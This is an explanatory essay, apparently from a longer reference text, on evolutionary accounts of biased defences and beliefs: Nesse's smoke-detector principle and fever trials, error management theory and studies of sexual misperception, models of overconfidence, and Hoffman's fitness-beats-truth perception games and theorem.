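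In one of his illustrations, a defence at level L does harm of 0.05L and leaves harm of 1/(L + 0.1) from the threat. The total harm is lowest where 0.05 = 1/(L + 0.1)², at a level of about 4.4. The defence and the threat then do about 0.22 of harm each. In a second version, the defence also does a fixed harm of 1. The best level is still 4.4, but the defence now does 1.22 of harm, more than five times as much as the threat. A doctor who compared the two might conclude that the defence was worse than the disease, even though the harm without any defence would have been 10.

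Bodies may also produce more or less defence than they aim for, and one error may be worse than the other. In the first version, a defence three units too weak adds about 0.31 to the total cost, while one three units too strong adds only 0.06. If a body is equally likely to overshoot or undershoot by three units, it does best to aim for about 6.3 instead of 4.4. Selection can thus favour a defence that is usually stronger than the situation requires. Where too much of a defence is catastrophic, the safer aim is somewhat below the level that would be best without error. For example, very high fevers can cause seizures, and severe diarrhoea can kill by dehydration.

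### Thresholds that change with experience

The best threshold depends on how common the danger is and how much harm each kind of error does, and an animal can learn about both. Many animals respond less to a cue that is never followed by harm. Therapists use the same process to treat phobias, by keeping a patient close to the feared object for anything from many minutes to hours. Brief exposures do not work, according to Nesse. Repeated attacks are evidence that predators are common, so they make a lower threshold sensible.

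This adjustment carries a risk, because people who have a panic attack tend to react as though they had met a real danger. Suppose the animal in the worked example came to believe that predators caused 10% of noises when they still caused only 1%. It would have about three and a half times as many alarms as before, nearly all of them false. If it then took those alarms as further evidence of predators, its threshold would fall again. Nesse suggests that panic disorder may be such a runaway process, and that drugs that prevent attacks may help partly by letting the threshold rise again.

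Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, apply similar reasoning to chronic pain. After an injury, the surrounding tissue becomes more sensitive, which discourages movement while it heals. Repeated pain can lower the pain threshold further, which makes pain more likely. They speculate that selection has built extra safeguards against this loop and that chronic pain may arise when the safeguards fail. Frank (2023), in *Disease from opposing forces in regulatory control*, argues more generally that fast triggers are prone to false signals, so the body needs strong brakes to oppose them, and that a system of strong opposing forces is easily thrown out of balance.

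The standard theory also treats each decision in isolation. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, used mathematical and computer models to show that this can predict even the direction of an effect wrongly. More predators can make prey less responsive to an ambiguous cue. An animal surrounded by predators cannot flee from every noise, because it also has to eat. It also loses less by being killed if another predator would probably kill it soon anyway. In the worked example, a rise in the base rate from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds of danger by 11. If the same change cut the value of surviving by more than a factor of 11, the best cut-off would go up. McNamara and Trimmer, in *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions*, likewise find that the standard predictions can fail when an animal faces a series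 of choices.

### Blocking a defence with drugs

Nesse developed the principle largely because of its bearing on medicine. In *What Questions Have Disappeared?* (2001), he argued that pain, cough and anxiety seem to be problems because they hurt and appear only when something is wrong, but are really solutions. Still, most instances are excessive or unnecessary, which he thought explained why doctors can so often suppress them without doing harm.

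Blocking alarms can be unsafe even when most of them are false. In the worked example, blocking twenty alarms saves 19 units, because 19 of them were false, but loses 100 on the one that was real. A doctor who blocked alarms at random would see no ill effects in most patients but would still do harm overall. Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, says that blocking gives a net benefit only if someone can anticipate when the normal response is likely to be essential.

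Doctors can often tell when a defence is unnecessary. They may know that a patient's cough is clearing nothing, or another treatment may already protect the patient. People may also reasonably give suffering more weight than it has in natural selection, so an alarm that is well set for reproduction may suit the patient badly. For example, if distress raises the harm of a false alarm from one unit to ten, then blocking twenty alarms, nineteen of them false, prevents 190 units of harm and causes 100.

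Blocking a defence does harm in some well-known cases. Suppressing a cough after surgery can lead to pneumonia. Nesse cites research from 1973 as grounds for not giving anti-diarrhoea drugs for *Shigella*, a bacterial infection of the gut, but adds that nobody knew whether the same applied to ordinary traveller's diarrhoea. People born unable to feel pain accumulate damage to their skin and joints and die early. Nesse and Schulkin report that patients who take anti-inflammatory drugs for osteoarthritis tend to lose their joints faster.

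Fever has been tested most directly. *Should we treat fever in critically ill patients?* describes two animal experiments. In the 1970s, Kluger and co-workers infected lizards, which depend on their surroundings for warmth. Those kept at 42°C survived, while all those at 34°C died. About thirty years later, Jiang and co-workers infected mice and kept some warm enough to have a body temperature of 39.7°C. Half of these survived, but all the mice at 37.5°C died.

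In people the results are less dramatic. *Antipyretic Use in Noncritically Ill Patients With Fever*, a review of fever-reducing drugs, describes a trial in which Graham and co-workers gave 60 healthy volunteers a cold virus and then aspirin, acetaminophen (paracetamol), ibuprofen or a placebo. Volunteers on aspirin or acetaminophen produced fewer antibodies against the virus and had worse nasal symptoms. But adults with colds usually have little or no fever, so the drugs may have acted in some way other than by lowering it. *Permissive versus restrictive temperature thresholds in critically ill children with fever* cites studies in which patients recovered faster from chickenpox and malaria without such drugs.

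Trials in intensive care have found little difference between treating a fever and leaving it alone. In a pooled analysis of eight trials in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, patients whose fever doctors controlled had 0.93 times the risk of death of the others, with a plausible range of 0.77 to 1.13. *Let fever do its job* reports that acetaminophen neither improved survival nor clearly harmed it in the HEAT trial. Two other trials, in which doctors cooled patients with meningitis or septic shock, ended early because more of the cooled patients were dying. However, doctors in the meningitis trial aimed to bring patients below normal temperature, not just to treat a fever.

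These findings fit the principle but test it only weakly. The animal experiments show that fever can be valuable, but not that the body produces it at the right threshold. An average effect near zero would be expected if fever is usually unnecessary and occasionally vital, but also if it does nothing for patients who already have antibiotics and a ventilator. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing which patients need their fever.

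### Good design, or something wrong?

The same reasoning can justify almost any overreaction. If an animal runs from noises that have a one-in-500 chance of being a predator, one can always say that a miss must be 499 times as harmful as a false alarm. That explains nothing unless someone measures the two harms separately. Nesse's own figures are only illustrations. He treats an unprotected attack as 1,000 times as harmful as flight in the 2005 paper and 100 times as harmful in the 2018 one. He acknowledged that the energy used in flight is measurable, but that the harm from failing to flee is hard to estimate because it depends on how often predators attack and how easily the animal could still escape. In 2005 he could find no data on how far dangerous and harmless cues overlap for any of the body's defences. He proposed giving animals increasing doses of a bacterial toxin and recording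 when fever starts, which would at least locate the threshold.

Observations of wild animals also fit more than one explanation. Marks and Nesse (1994), in *Fear and Fitness*, point out that many species on islands without predators lost their tendency to flee, and that newly arrived predators often wiped them out. Rare danger should favour a higher threshold for fleeing, but flight could also decay simply because it had become useless, without selection finely balancing false alarms against missed threats. Early flight, too, may save attention as well as protect against attack. Samia and Blumstein (2015), in *Birds Flush Early and Avoid the Rush*, studied 178 bird species and found that 79% fitted the hypothesis that birds leave soon after noticing a threat because watching it takes attention.

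In medicine, the danger is mistaking a real disorder for a well-set alarm. In his 2022 chapter *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective*, Nesse insists that disorders are not adaptations and have no net benefit. People range from far too anxious to far too fearless, and the fearless rarely seek treatment, although Marks and Nesse argue that too little fear is also a disorder. Nesse concedes that there are no data relating anxiety to reproduction in ancestral environments, so nobody can say what level is best. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* notes a suggestion that the principle may also apply to depression. That seems harder to defend, because the principle assumes that false alarms do little harm, and an episode of depression can disrupt a person's life for months.

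Frequent false alarms may also do more harm than their number suggests. People who hear a fire alarm too often stop responding to it (*An Online Anomaly Detection Approach for Fault Detection on Fire Alarm Systems*), so each false alarm makes the next real one less useful. Some people with panic attacks stop leaving the house. Small losses can also add up unnoticed. Nesse suspects that towns lose more than they gain by banning parking beside fire hydrants, and that they might be safer if they installed parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department. If C_FA includes only the energy spent on a single flight, it omits these harms and the calculated threshold will be too low.

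## Error management theory, and whether the bias lies in belief or in action, from 2000

Nesse applied the smoke-detector principle mainly to bodily defences and anxiety. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, extended the reasoning to what people think about one another. They argued that if one kind of mistake did more harm than the other over many generations, selection will have left people with a tendency to make the less harmful one. On this theory, some systematic errors result from good design, whereas psychologists had mostly treated them as a sign that the mind takes shortcuts. Critics accepted most of the reasoning about unequal harms, but asked whether it explains false beliefs or only cautious and bold behaviour.

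### How men and women misread each other

The test case came from an experiment that the psychologist Abbey published in 1982. In each session, a man and a woman who had never met talked for five minutes while another man and woman watched through one-way glass. The male observers thought the woman was more sexually interested in the man she was talking to than the female observers did.

Haselton and Buss explained this by comparing the harm done by each kind of mistake. An ancestral man who saw interest where there was none wasted some time and effort on courtship, while one who overlooked real interest lost a chance to have a child. Men should therefore tend to overestimate women's interest. A woman who wrongly believed that a man would stay with her might have to raise a child alone, but one who doubted a sincere man lost little, because he would probably keep trying to convince her. Women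 should therefore underestimate men's commitment. Haselton and Buss also predicted that men would not overestimate their own sisters' sexual interest, since they would not be missing a chance to mate.

In their first study, 217 undergraduates (113 men and 104 women) filled in questionnaires with seven-point scales. Women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.5, while men rated it at 4.0. Men's and women's ratings of women's commitment did not differ reliably. Men also saw more sexual interest than women did in behaviour such as smiling at someone at a party (3.7 against 3.4), but the difference was about the same whether the behaviour was a man's or a woman's. Men may simply see more sexual interest in everyone.

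The second study, with 168 women and 121 men, was more careful. Nobody can measure intentions directly, so Haselton and Buss compared each estimate of the other sex's intentions with what members of that sex said about themselves and what they said about others of their own sex. They reasoned that women probably understate their own sexual interest and exaggerate that of other women, who are their rivals, so the truth should lie between the two reports. An estimate outside that range would suggest an error. The scale ran from −3 to +3.

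| What people judged | Estimate by the other sex | Estimate by the same sex | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's sexual interest | 0.12 | −0.34 | −1.69 |
| Men's sexual interest | 1.01 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| Men's commitment | −1.27 | −0.99 | 0.55 |
| Women's commitment | 1.29 | 1.17 | 2.04 |

As the theory predicts, men's estimates of women's sexual interest were above both benchmarks, women's estimates of men's commitment were below both, and the other two estimates fell in between. The size of the error is much less certain than its direction, since men overestimated women's sexual interest by 0.46 points on one benchmark and by 1.81 on the other.

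The result for sisters is harder to interpret. The 59 men with a sister aged 15 or over rated her sexual interest at −1.03, which fell between the two yardsticks, and that of other women at 0.02. But the 72 women with a brother of that age rated his at −0.50 and that of other men at 1.37. This drop was larger and took their ratings below both yardsticks, although the theory predicted no overestimate for women to correct. Haselton and Buss acknowledged that people may simply avoid thinking of their siblings sexually. As a better test, they proposed checking whether men also stop overestimating the sexual interest of women past menopause.

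### A longer list of biases

In *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), Haselton and Nettle argued that the theory covers many other biases. It predicts that people will be fearful where a missed danger does great harm, and hopeful where a failed attempt does much less harm than a missed opportunity.

The clearest case in perception is approaching sounds. In experiments by Neuhoff and co-workers, people listened to loudspeakers moving on cables. They judged a sound that was getting louder to be faster than a matching sound that was getting quieter, and nearer even when the two were at the same distance. People also expect an approaching sound to reach them sooner than it does. Getting ready too early wastes a moment, which is less harmful than getting ready too late and risking being hit. Caution in action does not easily explain these results, because the listeners only reported what they heard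 and had nothing to dodge.

There is similar evidence about snakes and spiders. People who saw a series of pictures, some followed by an electric shock, overestimated how often shocks followed the pictures of snakes and spiders. They did not overestimate this for flowers, mushrooms or even damaged electrical outlets. Again, these are estimates of fact, so they suggest a bias in belief.

Other items on the list look more like action biases. In an experiment by Rozin and colleagues, people watched someone fill two containers from the same box of sugar, but preferred the one labelled "table sugar" to the one labelled "NOT sodium cyanide". People who understand that AIDS does not spread by mere contact still keep their distance from patients. In both cases, people appear to know the facts but act cautiously anyway.

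Sometimes it is not clear that anyone is making a mistake. First-year business students were more likely than second-years to take an unreturned phone call as a sign that the other person did not want to talk to them, especially if that person was a second-year. Haselton and Nettle suggest that newcomers to a group once had much to lose by overlooking hostility. But second-years may be less keen to call back first-years, in which case the first-years were right.

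Haselton and Nettle could group all these cases because they defined adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". On that definition, a person who avoids a container of sugar believes it is poisonous, whatever they say.

### Later tests of men's overestimates

The first studies relied largely on imagined situations, but researchers have since asked people about real encounters. In a survey Haselton published in 2003, women recalled men overestimating their sexual interest more often than underestimating it, while men reported both mistakes equally often. Such memories may be unreliable. Perilloux, Easton and Buss (2012), in *The Misperception of Sexual Interest*, instead arranged short meetings among 199 people and measured how they misperceived each other's interest.

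The main rival explanation is projection, the tendency to assume that others share one's feelings. Shotland and Craig suggested in 1988 that men want sex more than women do and judge women by their own desires. Haselton and Buss rejected this because men in their second study rated themselves (0.54), other men (1.29) and women (0.12) differently. But that only rules out men rating everyone the same as themselves. A man's estimate of a particular woman's interest could still rise with his own interest in her.

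Koenig (2005), in *Misperception of Romantic and Sexual Interests*, found evidence of this among friends. In two studies, students and their closest friend of the opposite sex each reported their own interest and guessed the other's. Men overestimated and women underestimated sexual interest, but only in the pairs that female students had recruited. In both studies, people's own interest strongly predicted how they misjudged their friend's. In the first, a person's sex no longer helped to predict these errors once Koenig controlled for the person's own interest.

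Lee, Sidari and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Sex Differences in Misperceptions of Sexual Interest* (2020). During speed-dating, 586 men and 640 women rated their sexual interest in each partner and guessed the partner's interest in them. Men tended to overestimate their partners' interest and women to underestimate it. The difference became negligible when Lee and colleagues accounted for projection and for sociosexual orientation (willingness to have sex without commitment). According to the British Psychological Society, both factors were more closely linked to the men than to the women.

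This is fairly strong evidence against a special mechanism that makes men overestimate women's interest. Men may differ from women only in how interested they are, and a woman with the same interest and the same attitude to casual sex should make much the same mistake. Selection could still have contributed, for example by making men keener on casual sex. The overestimate would then be a side effect of men projecting their own interest onto women, and could be explained without assuming that underestimating interest does more harm than overestimating it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Just Not That Into You* quotes Lee and colleagues' suggestion that the bias might not be a specialised adaptation. Projection may also be partly reasonable, because a person's own interest is some evidence of the other person's if attraction is often mutual.

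### Skewed action without false belief

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, raised a more basic objection. They agreed that people should make the less harmful mistake more often, but pointed out that a person can do this with perfectly accurate beliefs, as the calibrated animal did with its berries.

Let z be how many times more harm a miss does than a false alarm. The action threshold is then

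p > 1/(1 + z).

McKay and Efferson imagine a man for whom a missed opportunity is 99 times as bad as a rejection (z = 99), so he needs only a 1% chance of success to approach a woman. Suppose he knows that 2% of women would welcome his approach. He will approach every woman he meets and be rejected 98% of the time. Over 100 meetings, the rejections add up to a loss of 98 units, whereas staying away would mean two missed opportunities and a loss of 198. He knows the odds exactly, although an onlooker might think he overestimates his appeal.

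The difference in harm need not be nearly so extreme. McKay and Efferson also consider people who do not always choose the better option but become more likely to do so as the gap in payoffs grows. Let C be how often a person must act, and let S measure how strongly their choices respond to payoffs. They will act at least that often if

p > [1/(1 + z)] · [1 + ln(C/(1 − C))/S].

With S = 3, a person acts nine times out of ten when they think the event is 87% likely, if the two mistakes are equally harmful. That likelihood falls to 29% if a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm, and to 8% if it is twenty times as harmful. Because most of the drop comes from the first, modest difference in harm, large action biases should be common even among people with no belief bias.

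McKay and Efferson also questioned how Haselton and Nettle define an unbiased decision. Under that definition, a person should conclude "snake" whenever a snake would be more likely than a stick to produce the evidence. This works only if snakes and sticks are equally common. In their own illustration, there are nine sticks for every snake. Suppose that a certain shape is three times as common among snakes as among sticks. The odds that it is a snake are then 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. Someone who follows the supposedly unbiased rule will say "snake" every time they see that shape and be wrong three times out of four, because the rule doesn't account for how rare snakes are.

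If error management theory is only the claim that people make more of the less harmful kind of error, it adds little to expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. McKay and Efferson think its more original claim is that selection may produce cautious or bold action by giving people false beliefs. This requires the further assumption that something prevents people from forming accurate beliefs, because accurate beliefs combined with suitable caution would do at least as well. In the case of the approaching sound, for example, a listener would do best to know exactly when the object will arrive and get ready a little early. But if the listener's estimate is bound to be off, it is better for it to be too early than too late.

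### Why behaviour does not identify belief

Suppose that a person is unsure not only whether someone is interested in them but also how much the two mistakes matter. In a crowded room, a rejection might be so embarrassing that it is as bad as a missed opportunity. Let p be the chance that the other person is interested, q the chance that a miss is worse than a rejection in this setting, and z how many times worse it would be. Otherwise the two mistakes are equally bad. Approaching then costs 1 − p on average, and staying away costs p·[(1 − q) + q·z]. It is better to approach when

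p·[2 + q·(z − 1)] > 1.

The table shows four people who all approach someone whose real chance of being interested is 10%.

| Person | Believed chance of interest (p) | Believed chance that a miss is worse (q) | How many times worse (z) | p·[2 + q·(z − 1)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 100% | 11 | 1.2 |
| Ben | 10% | 50% | 21 | 1.2 |
| Cal | 20% | 50% | 9 | 1.2 |
| Dee | 30% | 25% | 9 | 1.2 |

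Cal and Dee overestimate the other person's interest, while Ann and Ben do not. Yet all four behave alike, and this holds even when their choices are noisy, as long as those choices respond equally strongly to payoffs. McKay and Efferson prove more generally that infinitely many combinations of the three quantities lead to the same action. A researcher who only counts how often people approach others therefore cannot tell what those people believe.

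Experimenters can better separate belief from action by controlling the payoffs. In a study by Wilke and Barrett, people watched a sequence of hits and misses, such as finding fruit or not, and predicted what would come next. They earned the same for every correct prediction, so unequal payoffs could not explain their choices. People tended to predict streaks, although the sequence was as random as a series of coin tosses. This does not quite prove that they held a false belief, because every way of guessing coin tosses succeeds equally often. Someone who knew the sequence was random could still predict streaks and lose nothing.

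McKay and Efferson suggest telling people in advance that 50 hits and 50 misses will appear in random order. If the first two are hits, only 48 of the remaining 98 are hits, so a miss is the better guess. Anyone who kept predicting another hit would now lower their expected earnings, which would be good evidence of a mistaken belief.

Experiments such as Abbey's also provide some evidence about beliefs, because male and female observers saw the same conversation and reached different conclusions. It seems they cannot all have been unbiased, though the disagreement alone does not show who was wrong. McKay and Efferson add that men and women might reasonably have started with different expectations because of different experiences before the experiment. In that case, their views should converge if they watched for long enough. But McKay and Efferson note that Haselton and Buss offer convincing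 evidence against a related idea.

Efferson, McKay and Fehr, in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (2020), tried to separate the two explanations. They varied how much participants lost by each kind of mistake, and used a cue meant to trigger a supposed evolved bias towards seeing someone's intentions behind events. When the losses were unequal, participants made more of the mistakes that lost them less, but the cue had no detectable effect on their choices. This is weak evidence that no such bias exists, because the cue may have failed to trigger it.

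Their mathematical model gives another reason why a belief bias might be hard to detect. Suppose someone looking at a stick starts with a 50% belief that it is a snake, and thinks that a glance gives the right answer 60% of the time. A glance that suggests a snake will raise their belief to 60%, and one that suggests a stick will lower it to 40%. If they are right about their accuracy, 40% of glances will suggest a snake, and their belief after one glance will average 48%. But if a bias they don't know about makes 70% of glances suggest a snake, their belief will rise to 54% on average, and more glances will tend to mislead them further.

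The same bias does less damage if the person has better evidence. Suppose that they trust a glance to be right 90% of the time, and that the bias again adds 30 percentage points to the chance of mistaking a stick for a snake. Their belief now falls to 42% on average. In general, beliefs move away from the truth only if the starting belief is below

α/(2g − 1),

where α is the added chance of error and g is how reliable the person thinks the evidence is. With g = 0.6 and α = 0.3 this is 1.5, so beliefs always move the wrong way. With g = 0.9 it is 0.375. An evolved bias can therefore lead people badly astray when they think their evidence is weak, but otherwise it may only slow their learning.

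### Could a false belief be the cheaper solution?

In *The evolution of error* (2013), Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues supplied the missing assumption about what prevents accurate beliefs. People often cannot track how likely each outcome is and how much harm each mistake does, and calculating the best choice takes time and effort. A biased belief might need less energy to produce, lead to a faster response, or be easier to evolve from the brain's existing machinery. Selection works through small changes that each have to be useful, so it can settle on a biased belief when every route to a better solution passes through something worse.

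Suppose that an animal follows a fixed rule of running from any danger it believes is more likely than not, but would do best to run from lions whenever the chance of one is above 1%. If selection can't change the rule, it can change the belief instead, by multiplying the animal's estimate of the odds of a lion by 99, so that it treats a 1% chance as a 50% chance. The animal will then run on the same occasions as one with accurate beliefs and a threshold of 1%.

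But an animal that also uses the false belief to decide where to live may abandon a good territory because it overestimates how common lions are. It is also not obvious why the belief should be easier to change than the rule. Both solutions require the brain to make one adjustment for lions, either to the odds or to the threshold, so a brain that can store an exaggeration for each danger could perhaps store a threshold for each just as easily.

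McKay and Efferson had already noticed a related difficulty. Selection might be unable to make every kind of judgment accurate if the mind uses the same general machinery for many tasks, so that improving one kind makes another worse. But many evolutionary psychologists think the mind consists largely of separate mechanisms for separate problems. If these work independently, selection should be free to make each of them accurate. Supporters of error management theory who hold this view need to identify some other constraint on accuracy, such as the energy used by the brain tissue that accurate inference requires.

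Johnson and colleagues point out that people do not reason like ideal Bayesians, and quote Kahneman and Tversky's conclusion that man "is not Bayesian at all". This supports the claim that constraints exist, but does not show that a particular error exists because it was the easiest way to produce caution. They also argue that two mistakes were almost never equally harmful over evolutionary history, so biases should be everywhere. That is a good argument for widespread biases in action, but it has little bearing on beliefs.

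Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) assessed earlier explanations of biased belief in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, published in the same issue of the journal. They accepted that a biased belief can be optimal, but argued that two kinds of recent proposal still lacked crucial elements. One kind appealed to the benefits of overestimating one's chances in a conflict, and the other to the benefits of deceiving oneself in order to deceive others. They suggested that a proper theory might have to analyse how the constraints evolve. This seems right, because a theorist who can assume a constraint against accurate belief whenever people turn out to be wrong can explain any error.

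### Overconfidence

In their 2009 review, McKay and Dennett considered positive illusions the only compelling candidate for false beliefs that are adaptive in themselves. These illusions are people's inflated views of their own qualities, their control over events and their future. They might help by making people more ambitious and persistent.

If believing in success makes success more likely, an overoptimistic belief could have a benefit that caution or boldness alone cannot provide. Suppose that a person who believes their chance of success is b actually succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.5b. The only accurate belief is then 40%, which gives a 40% chance of success. Someone who believes their chance is 60% is too optimistic, but they succeed half the time, which is more often than anyone with an accurate belief could. This argument depends on the belief itself having the effect. If extra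 effort raises the chance of success, a person with accurate beliefs could simply try harder.

Johnson and Fowler (2011), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, claimed that overconfidence can spread even without any such effect on performance and without fooling anyone else. In their model, two individuals can each claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it for nothing. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the stronger one wins. An individual's expected payoff is

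P(win)·(r − c) − P(lose)·c + P(unopposed)·r.

Each individual claims the prize if it thinks it is stronger than its rival. It sees the rival's strength with an error, which in the simplest version is ε too high or ε too low with equal probability. It also adds k when judging its own strength. A positive k represents overconfidence, and a negative k underconfidence.

When the prize is worth more than one and a half times the harm a fight does to each fighter, the only stable population is one in which everybody overestimates their own strength by ε. When it is worth less than a third of that harm, a population in which everybody underestimates their strength by ε is stable. In between, a mix of overconfident and underconfident individuals is stable, and so is an accurate population if the errors are small enough. Johnson and Fowler also simulated errors that follow a bell curve. Overconfidence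 then took over once the prize was worth more than about 0.7 times the harm from a fight, and accurate self-assessment was stable only at the exact point where the advantage switched from underconfidence to overconfidence. The threshold stayed at about 0.7 with three claimants, but fell to about 0.45 when winners suffered only a fifth of the harm that losers did.

Overconfidence can help an individual because a rival may back down. A weaker individual that boldly claims a prize sometimes gets it because a stronger rival is too cautious to contest it. A bold individual also avoids giving up prizes it would have won.

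However, the model does not require anyone to hold a false belief. An individual who overestimates its own strength by k and claims when it seems stronger behaves exactly like one who knows its own strength and claims unless the rival looks more than k stronger, so the same equations describe both. For the second individual, claiming against a rival that looks somewhat stronger can be the best response to accurate odds.

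Suppose an individual has an accurate view of itself, but everyone else in the population behaves as though they were ε stronger than they are. The individual meets a rival who looks very slightly stronger. Because of the error in what it sees, the rival is equally likely to be about ε stronger or about ε weaker.

- If the rival is really stronger, it will always claim the prize. The individual fights and loses, at a cost of c.
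- If the rival is really weaker, it will claim half the time, depending on its own error. The individual then wins r − c after a fight, or gets r without one.

The expected value of claiming is therefore

−c/2 + (r − c)/4 + r/4 = r/2 − 3c/4,

which is positive when r is greater than 1.5c. This is exactly the point at which overconfidence takes over in the model. If the rival looks more than ε stronger, on the other hand, it really is stronger and will always fight, so claiming can only lose. An individual with accurate beliefs who understood the situation would thus choose the same policy as the overconfident population.

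Johnson and Fowler recognise part of this. In their supplement, they show that the overconfident rule makes individuals behave as if they had calculated the expected result of a risky choice. They give a lower value, r/4 − 3c/4, for claiming against a rival who looks slightly stronger, and so suggest that some individuals would need a taste for risk. But that value leaves out the cases in which the rival claims and turns out to be weaker, and once those are included, no taste for risk is necessary. Johnson and Fowler still prefer overconfidence as an explanation because it requires much less calculation. This is the constraint argument again, which the model does not test because it includes no penalty for calculating.

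The two explanations predict different behaviour when uncertainty disappears. Suppose an animal that usually sees its rivals poorly gets a clear view of one slightly stronger than itself. If its beliefs are accurate and it is bold only because appearances are unreliable, it should back down. If it overestimates its own strength, it will still claim the prize and lose the fight.

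## The claim that perception tuned to payoff drives out accurate perception, 2010 to 2021

The disputes over error management are about what people conclude from what they see and hear. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, has applied a similar argument to perception itself. Hoffman thinks that selection favours a payoff-tuned encoding, which groups states of the world by what they are worth to the animal, regardless of how those states are ordered or how alike they are. He claims that animals with such senses would drive more accurate perceivers to extinction. His evidence is a series of simulated contests and a theorem. These use different definitions of accurate perception, and the results depend heavily on the definition.

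### The foraging games

In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) modelled animals that compete in pairs for three territories. Each territory holds between 1 and 100 units of a resource such as food. One animal chooses first, the other chooses from what is left, and animals that do well leave more offspring.

In the simplest games, more of the resource was always better. One kind of animal saw the exact quantity in each territory, while the other saw green if the quantity was above a cut-off and red if it was below. The red-and-green animals usually won, because Mark and colleagues reduced both kinds' payoffs for every bit of information they used and let the animal that saw less choose first. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Red and green were crude but accurate, and they preserved order, since every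 green territory held more than every red one.

In later games the payoff peaked at 50 units and fell on either side. Water has this kind of payoff, because an animal can die of thirst or drown. Animals that saw exact quantities competed against two kinds that had only three percepts each. One kind had an order-preserving encoding, with red for low quantities, yellow for medium ones and green for high ones. The other had a payoff-tuned encoding, with green for quantities near the peak, yellow for those somewhat above or below it, and red for both extremes.

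A smaller example shows why the grouping matters. *The interface theory of perception* (Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, 2015) describes simulated robots that collect soda cans from squares holding 0 to 10 cans. The payoffs for 0 to 10 cans are, in order, 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose every number of cans is equally likely and a forager chooses between two squares.

| What the forager can tell apart | Average payoff |
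|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 |
| "Fewer than 3" from "3 or more" | 5.2 |
| "3 to 7" from "anything else" | 6.0 |
| The exact number | 6.4 |

The two foragers in the middle rows each have two percepts. The order-preserving forager uses the best cut-off available to it, but cannot distinguish a square with five cans from a nearly worthless one with nine. The payoff-tuned forager can distinguish these squares but confuses no cans with ten, which doesn't matter because both are worth nothing. If the payoff rose with the number of cans, the best way to group squares by payoff would also preserve their order, and the two foragers would have the same percepts.

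The full games gave the same result. Against an order-preserving opponent and before any deductions, order-preserving animals averaged 60.2, payoff-tuned animals 63.2 and animals with exact perception 65.7. Exact perception also scored highest against the other two kinds of opponent. Payoff-tuned animals took over only when animals with exact perception lost more than about 4.3% of their payoff for the information they used. This threshold fell to 2.8% with thirty territories, and to 0.5% with thirty resources in each of three territories.

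The penalty for exact perception looks too high. Under Mark and colleagues' formula, the exact perceiver's penalty is about 16 times that of either rival, and more than three-quarters of it is for remembering a separate payoff for each of the hundred quantities. An animal could instead remember that 50 is best and that quantities closer to 50 are better. The penalty per bit would then have to be about five times as high for the payoff-tuned animals to win. Mark and colleagues say only that selection can drive accurate perception to extinction, not that it always does.

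Hoffman and colleagues later made a stronger claim, that accurate perception survives only where payoff rises or falls steadily with the quantity perceived. They think such payoffs are rare, partly because bodies need to keep many things within limits, which is a good reason. They also argue that such payoffs make up a vanishing share of all possible payoff functions. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) extend this kind of argument to other structures in experience, such as symmetries. But real payoffs are not drawn at random from all possible functions. Even with the peaked payoff, five cans are worth almost the same as six, which would be very unlikely if payoffs were random.

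### The Fitness Beats Truth theorem

The games cover particular cases, so Hoffman's group looked for a general proof. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of choosing between territories. An animal receives a percept x from each territory. It knows the probability P(w | x) that the territory is in state w given x, and the payoff f(w) of each state.

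- **Truth.** For each percept, the animal finds the single most probable state and assumes that it is the actual one. It then chooses the territory whose assumed state has the highest payoff.
- **Fitness-only.** For each percept, the animal works out the expected payoff, F(x) = Σ P(w | x)·f(w), over all the states that could have produced it. It then chooses the territory where this is highest.

Suppose an animal must choose between two territories. Its percept of the first means a 60% chance of a payoff of 0 and a 40% chance of a payoff of 10, while its percept of the second means a certain payoff of 3. An animal using Truth assumes the first territory is worth 0, because that is its most likely state, and takes the 3. An animal using Fitness-only values the first territory at 0.4 × 10 = 4 and chooses it, which has the higher average payoff.

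Both animals have the same accurate probabilities, but only the Fitness-only animal uses all of them. The Truth animal treats a 60% chance as a certainty. In the berry example, slightly bitter berries were probably harmless. The bold animal ate them, as a Truth animal would, while the animal with calibrated beliefs refused them, as a Fitness-only animal would.

The theorem is therefore a result about decisions. Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, makes much the same point, that one strategy uses the peak of a probability distribution while the other averages over it. The theorem does not compare payoff-tuned encodings with order-preserving ones, because both animals start with the same percepts. Prakash and colleagues chose the most likely state to represent accurate perception because this guess has the best chance of being exactly right. They add that people seem to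 see one definite scene rather than a blur of possibilities. But a person who sees one scene can still know how uncertain it is, for example when driving in fog.

According to Prakash and colleagues, over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1),

where |X| is the number of percepts. Dominating here means taking over the population from any starting mix. The bound is zero for three percepts, one half for five, 78% for ten and 98% for a hundred.

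In the proof, Fitness-only picks the territory with the highest expected payoff, so Truth can never pick a better one. Fitness-only can fail to dominate only if both strategies have the same first choice. With n percepts, Prakash and colleagues count n ways for this to happen out of n(n − 1)/2 pairings. That gives a probability of 2/(n − 1), so the bound is 1 − 2/(n − 1).

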